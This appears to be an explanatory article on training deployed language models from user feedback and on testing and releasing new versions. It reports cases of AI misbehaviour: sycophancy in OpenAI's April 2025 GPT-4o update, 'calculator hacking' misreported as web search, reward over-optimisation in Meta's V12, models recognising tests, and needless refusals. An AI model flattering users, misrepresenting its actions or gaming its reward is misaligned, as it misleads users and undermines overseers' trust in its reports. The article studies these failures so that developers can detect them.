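Imitating only the positive examples worked better than also training on the negative ones. Negative examples showed which selection to avoid but not which one to make. They also cause problems as they age, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and training can keep pushing down an action that is already unlikely. Chen and colleagues controlled this with importance weights, which shrink as the action becomes less likely. Positive examples don't need this protection and stay useful for longer, since a selection that was right last month is still right for the same description.

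The experiment's 7,230 games cost $11,180, mostly to pay the crowdworkers who played them. A deployed product wouldn't have that expense. But the game is much simpler than most products, because a player's reaction usually concerns the latest selection and there is a definite right answer.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* applies the idea to ordinary chats. In WildChat, 26.5% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, and only 1.25% expressed approval. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rewrite its answers in light of the feedback. They trained it to prefer the rewrite $y^+$ to the original $y^-$ by maximising the average of

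$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\beta$ sets how strongly training responds to each pair, and $x$ includes a summary of the user's apparent past preferences. This method, direct preference optimisation, has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but an answer's score is how much more likely training has made that answer.

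A judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time. This rose to 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the user's feedback, or 52.0% when the rewrites used the feedback. So the feedback itself accounted for about 6 of the nearly 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval, the standard test that corrects for length, the feedback added only half a point.

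The results depended heavily on filtering. The researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that were no better than the original, and also removed low-quality examples. Without filtering, the gain on the first test was only 2.5 points. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from 10 users.

Using an archive of another model's chats caused a further problem. The researchers didn't want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer might not apply to Llama's. A developer training on its own product's conversations wouldn't have this problem. The researchers expect a live loop to bring much larger gains, but they haven't tested that.

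### Retraining once a week

Many products have too little traffic for Cursor's approach, or their outcomes take too long to arrive. Their developers can instead collect feedback for a week or more and then retrain. MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop* reports that Trajectory, a startup that runs such loops for other companies, retrains models weekly and hopes to do so hourly or after every interaction. Its early customers include Harvey, which makes legal software, and Decagon, which makes customer support agents.

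Weekly retraining gives the refund shop time to see which cases reopen, filter the data, and let people object to its use. But more of the data will be stale, especially if feedback about one version arrives after the company has released the next. AI Engineer, which organises the conference where Feng spoke, reports that Trajectory is extending self-distillation, the approach behind Cursor's hints, to cover this delayed feedback.

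Updating the model's weights after every conversation would reduce the delay, but a single conversation is weak evidence, and a malicious one could affect other users before anyone had checked it. A better approach would be to update the system's memory of that user immediately and change the weights only after other users give similar feedback.

### Changing the instructions instead

A developer can also use the records to improve the *harness*, the software around the model. *HarnessX* (2026) defines this as the prompts, tools, memory and control flow that determine what the model sees and does. If the refund assistant keeps giving an old deadline, the shop can correct the deadline in the assistant's instructions within minutes and reverse the change just as quickly.

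In the talk *Continual Learning*, Karanam, one of Trajectory's founders, suggests deciding whether to train a lesson into the model's weights by how widely it applies and what kind of lesson it is. If a model keeps using a tool incorrectly for everyone, training should fix it. If one user never wants the agent to delegate work, that preference belongs in the text the model reads for that user. A fact such as a company's removal from a stock exchange should also stay out of the weights.

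Changing the harness still requires good tests. Replit, whose agent builds applications from plain-language descriptions, takes some of its tests from real use. According to ZenML, Replit's ViBench test gives an agent a product description drawn from anonymised sessions and asks it to build the application from scratch. A second agent then operates the finished application to check that it works. Replit's Telescope tool groups short summaries of sessions to find failures nobody thought to test for, according to The AI Corner's *The Learning Layer You Actually Own*. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) credits Replit's evaluation loop with turning weeks of engineering into overnight gains, but it is a promotional description of a conference session and gives no figures.

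Engineers can try one change at a time and keep it if the score improves. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, reports that this method often does as well as more elaborate ones and needs fewer tests. Like training, this method can over-optimise against a judge, so the final version also needs fresh tests.

Instructions also cost money on every request. Adding 2,000 tokens to each of a million daily requests adds 2 billion tokens a day. At Composer 2.5's standard price of $0.50 per million input tokens, that would cost $1,000 a day, though reusing previously processed text can reduce this. The rules in a long list may also conflict, and instructions written for one model may not suit the next.

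| Way to update | Typical delay | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on live use | Hours | Very high traffic, fast releases and constant checks for reward hacking | Quick, clear reactions to similar tasks |
| Training on follow-up messages | Days or longer | Interpreting the messages and filtering out bad feedback | Users often explain what was wrong |
| Weekly retraining | A week or more | Handling stale data and testing each version | Moderate traffic or slow outcomes |
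| Changing prompts and tools | Minutes to days | Staff time, tests and longer inputs | Facts, rules and products whose weights the developer can't change |

For most developers, it makes sense to try an instruction first. If the model follows it and the tests improve, they may not need to train the model. If the instruction works but is too long or expensive to include in every request, the developer can use it as a hint in training, as Cursor does, and then remove it from the prompt. If no instruction produces the right behaviour, the model probably needs examples or rewards.

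## Testing the new version and releasing it

A separate judge can help a developer choose between checkpoints, but it can't show how users will react or detect problems it wasn't instructed to check for. Developers therefore put a new version through a series of release gates, starting with tests that involve no users.

| Gate | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Lost skills and known faults | Faults nobody has written a test for |
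| Replay of recent conversations | Changes in how often faults occur, and some new faults | Very rare faults and users' reactions |
| Expert use | Odd tone and other faults that are hard to define | Rare faults |
| Small A/B test | Changes in what users do | Slow effects, and harm that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Gradual rollout | Rarer faults and technical overload | Slow effects |
| Monitoring and rollback | Faults that appear only at full scale | Anything the developer doesn't measure |

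The developer should decide what counts as passing before seeing the results, because a team that has spent weeks on a new version will be tempted to excuse a poor score. The refund shop might require the new version to give the correct deadline for all 200 of its fixed test questions. It might then replay last week's questions, have staff use the assistant for an afternoon, and only then release it to 5% of customers.

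### Replaying real conversations

Replay tests a new model on whatever customers have recently asked, whereas people usually write fixed tests with particular faults in mind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does replay. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. An automatic audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. Language models with fixed instructions then count how often each known kind occurs. After the release, they repeat the count on real traffic to check how well the first count predicted it.

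The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 of the 13 right. Replay's median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15.

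Replay had more trouble beating the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average error was no lower. It did better where rates had changed substantially, which is where a release gate is most useful. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can reduce.

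Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and about 99% or more of conventional tests.

One limitation is that the new model writes only one answer per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier ones, so replay may miss a fault that builds up over many turns. Rare faults are also a problem. If a fault affects a fraction $r$ of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ replays is

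$$1-(1-r)^N \approx 1-e^{-rN}$$

With 1,000 replays, the refund shop has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.3% of answers, but only a 26% chance if it affects 0.03%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a limit of about one case in 200,000 messages for its experiments.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents change files and call other software. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead gave a second model access to a copy of the code and records of past tool calls, and had it imitate the tools' responses. Another model did hardly better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones.

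A developer without its own logs can use public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 chats from WildChat to predict how often faults occur in real use. For ordinary chat, the predicted rates were usually within a factor of about three of the actual rates, but errors were about 37 times larger for faults in agents' work, which is rare in WildChat.

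### How many prompts an A/B test needs

Replay can't show whether users will like the new answers, so the developer also needs a live test. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of independent observations each version needs:

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference the developer wants to detect and $p$ is the average of the two rates. The $z$ terms, which come from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

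Suppose users react to 0.1% of answers, and the developer wants to detect a 5% relative rise, to 0.105%. Then $p = 0.001025$ and $\delta = 0.00005$, so

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.001025 \times 0.998975 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{0.00005^2} \approx 6.4 \text{ million}$$

Each version needs about 6.4 million prompts. A product that receives 10 million prompts a day and gives 1% of its traffic to each version would need 64 days to collect them. Detecting a 5% relative rise in something that happens 30% of the time would take only about 15,000 observations per version.

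With a million prompts per version, Meta's Love-reaction test had only about a 56% chance of detecting a true rise of 9.7%, the gain reported for the moderate version.

Rare harms are even easier to miss. If a new version doubles the rate of dangerous answers from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a test with a million prompts per version will miss the increase more than half the time. A developer who reports "no significant increase in harm" should also report how large an increase the test could have detected.

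### Why prompts from one user don't count separately

The formula assumes that observations are independent, but A/B tests usually assign versions by user rather than by prompt, and each user sends many prompts. Some people give hearts freely and others never do. If one user assigned to the new version gives ten hearts, they can't be counted as ten independent pieces of evidence because they all reflect the same person's habit.

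Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which every user sends $m$ prompts. The variance is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar one user's reactions are to each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than those of different users, and 1 if each user always reacts in the same way. With ten prompts per user and $\rho = 0.05$, the factor is 1.45, and the test above needs 9.3 million prompts per version instead of 6.4 million.

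Correlation between prompts from the same user could change the conclusion of Meta's test. Han and colleagues report a p-value of 0.034 for the moderate version, meaning that if it received hearts at the same rate as the baseline, a difference at least this large would appear 3.4% of the time. They assigned users at random but calculated the p-value as if the prompts were independent. If the true variance is 17% higher than this calculation assumes, the p-value rises above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With ten prompts per user, a correlation $\rho$ of 0.02 would be enough to raise it that far, and a $\rho$ of 0.05 would give a p-value of 0.08. The aggressive version's 28% gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times higher.

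Real users send different numbers of prompts, so developers need a more general calculation. Let $S$ be the number of hearts a user gives and $N$ the number of prompts the user sends. With $k$ users and an overall rate of $R$ hearts per prompt, the variance of that rate is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S - RN)}{k\,\bar{N}^2}$$

where $\bar{N}$ is the average number of prompts per user, and $S - RN$ is how many more hearts a user gives than an average user would for the same number of prompts. The developer can estimate all of these from old logs before the test. When Zhou and colleagues did this at Apple, an experiment that the simple formula had put at one week turned out to need four.

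Developers can check their analysis by giving two random groups of users the same version. If they repeat this many times and find a "significant" difference in much more than 5% of cases, their calculation is understating the uncertainty.

### Effects that change with time

Users may try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, which statisticians call a novelty effect. Other effects grow slowly, such as a loss of trust in a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, where a typical test lasts between three days and three months. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

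The experts agreed that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the exceptions include changes to the quality of content, which may be the closest comparison for a flattering chatbot. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

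Return visits respond especially slowly. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in how a social media platform ranks content can take about a month to produce half its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

Long tests can mislead if the developer counts only people who still use the product, a problem described in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026). Suppose 1,000 people get each version. Everyone with the old version stays, and they send an average of 10 messages each. With the new version, 100 people leave and the other 900 send an average of 10.5. Messages per active user rise by 5%, but total messages fall by 5.5%. Dividing total messages by the number of people originally assigned to each version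 avoids this mistake.

A developer using a fast loop can't spend months testing each release. One solution is a *holdout*, a random group of users who keep an old version while everyone else gets the updates. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) notes that such groups are often part of online testing. If twelve releases each appear to raise satisfaction by 1%, the total gain should be almost 13%. A comparison with the holdout might show only 5%, because some of the gains were temporary or due to chance.

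The developer can't use the holdout to identify which release caused a problem. Keeping an old model running also costs money, and users in the holdout miss improvements. The developer should still give them urgent safety fixes, and could replace the group with a new one every six months or so.

### Rollout, monitoring and rollback

After a successful A/B test, the developer can release the new version in stages to a growing share of users. In a product with a million conversations a day, a fault that affects one conversation in 50,000 will appear about once every five days while 1% of users have the new version, and 20 times a day once everyone has it. Each stage should last long enough for feedback to arrive, which is at least a week for the refund shop.

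Automatic monitoring can then lead a developer to withdraw a new version quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, automatic tools had detected an increase in flagged content.

To roll back quickly, the developer has to keep the previous version ready to run. The developer also has to decide what to do with the feedback collected while the withdrawn version was live. If that version earned thumbs-up ratings through flattery, training on those ratings could bring the flattery back.

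### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had gone through most of these checks, but had to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a detailed account. The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

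OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small group who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' doubts and the favourable test results, and it decided to release the version based on the results.

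The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

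OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, which tests it ran and why it released the update, but it is less certain what caused the sycophancy. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It has seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly. OpenAI could have tested its main explanation by retraining the model without the ratings reward, but it reports no such experiment.

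The explanation is plausible, and a small example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.20 more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.08. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.12, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, and training starts to favour it. Engineers therefore need to test the combined version and check whether each individual change shrinks the lead.

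OpenAI judged the A/B test partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to training, so adding more users wouldn't have helped. The test needed a measure that training hadn't targeted, such as experts' ratings of honesty in a random sample of answers.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from current and former employees. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to this version, known internally as HH. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, whereas OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The article also reports that staff found that the cause was giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. This is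 more definite than OpenAI's published explanation, but the article doesn't describe the evidence for it.

The rollback was only a partial solution. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. If each new version is compared only with the one before it, flattery can increase gradually without any version failing a test. Comparing every version with a much older one would make the trend easier to see.

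### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's two accounts of the incident contain a long list of promised changes. Outsiders can check some of them.

| Promise | Public evidence that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Strong |
| Improve offline and A/B tests | Good for offline tests |
| Let users choose ChatGPT's personality | Strong |
| Announce even subtle updates and list known limitations | Mixed |
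| Block releases over behaviour problems, even if A/B results are good | Weak |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for some releases | None in the release notes |
| Give expert testing and long-term satisfaction more weight | Hard to check from outside |

The best evidence comes from sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the test results may overstate the improvement if a similar grader produced them.

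OpenAI appears to use such tests for small updates too. When it made GPT-5 "warmer", it said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, according to a user who quoted the announcement in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. In October 2025, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced more test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The replay method also clearly improves OpenAI's offline tests.

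OpenAI has been less consistent in what it announces. It listed known limitations for two releases in June 2025, but its notes on four updates to its Instant models between February and May 2026 mention only improvements to their behaviour. In January 2026 it reduced how long one model thinks before answering, and accidentally also reduced the thinking time in the setting meant for longer thinking. OpenAI explained this in release notes dated 4 February, more than three weeks later.

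It is hardest to tell whether behaviour problems now stop releases, since companies rarely announce the versions they decide not to release. The o4-mini rollback shows that OpenAI acts on automatic warnings, but flagged content is easier to measure than a personality that "feels off". The pressure to favour usage figures has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal to increase daily users 5% by the end of the year.

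### Rules for systems that change after release

Regulators usually assess a product before it goes on sale, which works poorly if the developer retrains it every week. The EU and the US have both dealt with this by letting companies get some future changes assessed in advance.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, the Act's term for biased outputs influencing the system's future inputs. For example, a hiring tool may give applicants from one group low scores, so recruiters don't interview them. The records then contain few successful hires from that group, and retraining on those records lowers the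 group's scores further.

High-risk systems must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. They need a new one after a *substantial modification*, a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The maker of the hiring tool could therefore retrain it monthly on new applications without a new assessment each time, provided the original assessment covered this plan and the limits on accuracy and bias that each version must meet. If the maker later started using the tool to decide whom to dismiss, it would need a new assessment.

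The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that keeps updating an old product may bring it under the Act.

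A refund assistant or a coding tool isn't normally high-risk. Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to companies that supply *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT. These suppliers must document their models, and suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life. They don't need the government's approval for each update. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model generally takes on a supplier's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies that retrain a model on customer conversations would use close to that much.

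In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar system for medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI software two years later.

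For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner, and promise to release a version only if it still detects at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of scans. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release versions that meet this condition without a new application. The maker would normally need a new application to make the software detect tumours as well.

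The FDA's plans don't cover general chat assistants or coding tools, even when people ask them health questions. OpenAI therefore didn't need a regulator's permission under either system for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The EU's rules on general-purpose models didn't take effect until three months later.

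## A full record: fifteen model versions at Meta

Companies usually publish only parts of their loops. *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie and colleagues, describes a full loop and gives results for all fifteen versions of the model, including one that failed. The model plays chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can talk to characters that other people made with AI Studio, a tool that Meta began rolling out in the US in July 2024 (Meta, 2024). Early examples included a guide to local dining customs and a dog that offers positive affirmations.

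Nie and colleagues started work in January 2024. They developed versions V1 to V7 before the launch and released V8 to V15 between August 2024 and March 2025.

### One cycle

Each cycle begins with a sample of recent conversations from both the public and internal testers. Safety classifiers screen the sample, and automatic checks are meant to keep identifying details out of all later steps.

Annotators then judge which of two responses is more engaging. Some read a recorded conversation and compare two possible replies. Others chat with the models and see two responses at every turn. They also mark responses that break a character's instructions, such as when a gruff pirate turns polite, and rewrite them where necessary.

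The team trains two kinds of reward model on these judgements. A pointwise model scores each response separately, and a pairwise model compares two. Other models learn from users' behaviour to predict whether someone will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

The next step is *rejection sampling*. For each prompt, the team picks the most suitable candidate model, has it write several responses, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, if its score passes a threshold. Some of the candidates have 405 billion weights. The model Meta serves to users has only 70 billion, which makes it cheaper to run, but it can learn from the larger models' responses.

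Training starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open Meta model, and has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate the selected responses, mixed with safety examples and some of Llama's original training data, which helps it keep its general skills.
2. A small round of direct preference optimisation fixes urgent problems of safety and style.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the last message of a recorded conversation, and training favours those with the highest reward. The reward covers only that one reply, not how the conversation continues.

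Offline tests measure general knowledge, maths and coding, and check for faults such as needless refusals, preachy replies and walls of text. A version that passes these tests and a safety review goes into a seven-day A/B test. Typically, 10% of traffic goes to the new version and another 10% to the current one. Conversations with the released version then provide data for the next cycle.

### What engagement means here

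Nie and colleagues judge each A/B test by two measures. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of days on which a user engaged:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{days on which user } i \text{ engaged}}{\text{days in the test}}$$

*Engagement depth* is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among people who engaged at all. If $S_i$ is user $i$'s total over the test, then

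$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

Depth leaves out people who never engage, so it can rise because people leave, just as messages per active user can. Breadth would fall in that case, so a developer needs to look at both.

The table gives the change in each measure, with 95% confidence intervals, and the *win rate*, which is how often the pointwise reward model gave the new version's response a higher score than the old version's.

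| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
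| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight released versions improved engagement. That count holds for breadth (all but V8) and for depth (all but V12), so six versions improved on both. For four of those six (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both gains are clearly distinguishable from zero. The intervals come from totals for each user, so they allow for correlation between one user's messages.

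Not all of these gains came from learning from users. V9 was the first version that could make images on request. In a separate comparison with a text-only version, this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about the same as V9's entire gain. V10 began to offer images without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement in that version.

Nie and colleagues also caution that the growth in engagement over the nine months after launch wasn't entirely due to changes in the model. If every test had compared a version with the one before it, and every gain had lasted, the gains would compound to about 21% for breadth and 74% for depth. They don't report a holdout, so readers can't tell how much of this lasted.

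The model also became much better at staying in character. In chats where staff and experts were mildly provocative, a judge found that 26.6% of V2's responses broke the character's instructions, compared with 5.8% of V8's. Most of this improvement came before the public launch, since V7 was already at 7.5%. Nie and colleagues credit the annotators, who had been marking and rewriting such responses. On a broader set of tests, the rate fell less, from about 27% for V1 to 16% for V15.

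Specialising made the model worse at maths and programming. V7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult maths problems, while the general Llama model of the same size scored 68.0%. On a test of basic programming, V7 scored 66.6% and the general model 86.0%. Meta could reasonably accept these lower scores, since few people ask a chat character to write code.

### Why version 12 failed

V12's win rate on user traffic, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7%, the highest of any version Meta had made. Its win rate on internal traffic was only 43.7%. When real users tried it, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%.

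Nie and colleagues diagnose over-optimisation against the reward model. V12 had become better at getting high scores from one reward model on one kind of prompt, whereas a model that had become better at conversation in general should have won on both kinds of traffic. They also blame heavy use of emojis, though their main table shows only a small rise in responses containing them, from 15.9% for V11 to 16.7% for V12.

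The diagnosis fits the win rates, but the paper doesn't report retraining V12 with less reinforcement learning to test this. The drop in depth is barely distinguishable from zero, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.6%. V12 may have been about as good as V11, but that would still be a serious failure of the reward model, which had predicted a large improvement.

After V12, the team adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that V13, V14 and V15 kept to this limit and that engagement recovered. But their table lists a 68.1% win rate on user traffic for V14, which had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11, at 66.5%, had the second largest. A strict 65% limit would have blocked both, along with V12. Among the other seven versions, those with higher win rates on user traffic generally had larger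 gains in breadth.

The pairwise reward model gave V14 a win rate of 64.0% and V12 one of 66.8%, which offers some support for the rule. But two versions less than three points apart can't establish the win rate at which the danger begins. Elsewhere in the paper the limit is 70%, which does separate V12 from the rest, but any limit set just below the score of a single failed version would do that.

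The gap between the two win rates is a more convincing warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. This evidence also rests on one failure, but there is good reason to expect the sign to work elsewhere, because real improvements should carry over from one source of conversations to another. A high win rate alone is ambiguous, since a much better model should also win often. It would make more sense as a reason to have people compare the responses before release than as a reason to reject the version. Nie and colleagues report such human comparisons only up to V7.

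### Fresh prompts and ageing reward models

Several A/B tests each changed one part of the training process. In one, the team started from the same checkpoint and used reinforcement learning to train one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

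In both cases the model wrote new responses during training, so only the conversations leading up to them could be out of date. But those conversations contain the character's earlier replies, so with old prompts the model practises continuing conversations of a kind it no longer has.

Reward models went out of date too. Whenever a new batch of annotators' comparisons arrived, the team trained a new reward model on all the data so far. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators on its newest batch and on the next one, which it hadn't seen. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

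| Newest batch in training | Recorded chats: that batch | Recorded chats: next batch | Live chats: that batch | Live chats: next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

On the next batch of live chats between annotators and the models, the first two reward models were barely more accurate than chance. Retraining them with the new batch restored their accuracy without reducing it on the old ones. A developer that keeps last month's reward model to save money on annotation may therefore be training the new version on a nearly random reward signal. It isn't clear how much of the decline came from changes in the chat model and how much from changes in what people talked about.

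Annotators often disagreed about which response was more engaging, so the team had three people label the same pairs. When they tested a pointwise reward model against one randomly chosen label per pair, training on the unanimous pairs appeared to make no difference, with accuracy at 59.0% before and after. When they tested the same model only on unanimous pairs, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Training on single labels worked just as well, reaching 71.0% on the same test. For a team with a limited budget, this suggests paying for several labels per pair in the test set and one per pair elsewhere.

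The choice of algorithm made a smaller difference. Switching from an online form of direct preference optimisation to GRPO added 1.5% to breadth, probably because GRPO uses the scores of all the responses to a prompt. The team also changed its training prompts to ones where the model's responses received widely differing scores, because a low average score was a poor sign of difficulty. These prompts also suit GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of responses that all score the same.

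In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so the reward model could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and they now clean up the prompts as well. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to a cheerful tone, which tends to come with emojis. Training on prompts without emojis and checking whether the number still rose would help to distinguish these explanations.

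Live traffic also exposed faults that the team might not have thought to test for. The model often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English responses to Hindi prompts higher. The team cut the error rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5% by adding comparisons to correct the reward model and training examples taken from the failures.

### Why user signals only rank candidates

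Meta had millions of users and could have trained directly on their reactions, as it did with Love reactions in its assistant. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made the models predicting thumbs-up and continued conversation unsafe as rewards. In a small study, these models still gave mostly the same results as the annotators' reward model on which versions were better.

| Bias | What happens in the data | What the signal model learns |
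|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users ignore a clarifying question and rate the final answer | To score wordy answers above questions |
| Ending bias | Users often give a thumbs-up as they leave, when thanks and good wishes are common | To favour flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role play and image requests | To recognise the type of request instead of judging the response |
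| Earlier context | Users react to how the whole conversation has gone | To credit the latest response for the mood of earlier ones |

The signal models' scores also kept rising up to and including V12, so they apparently gave no warning of its failure.

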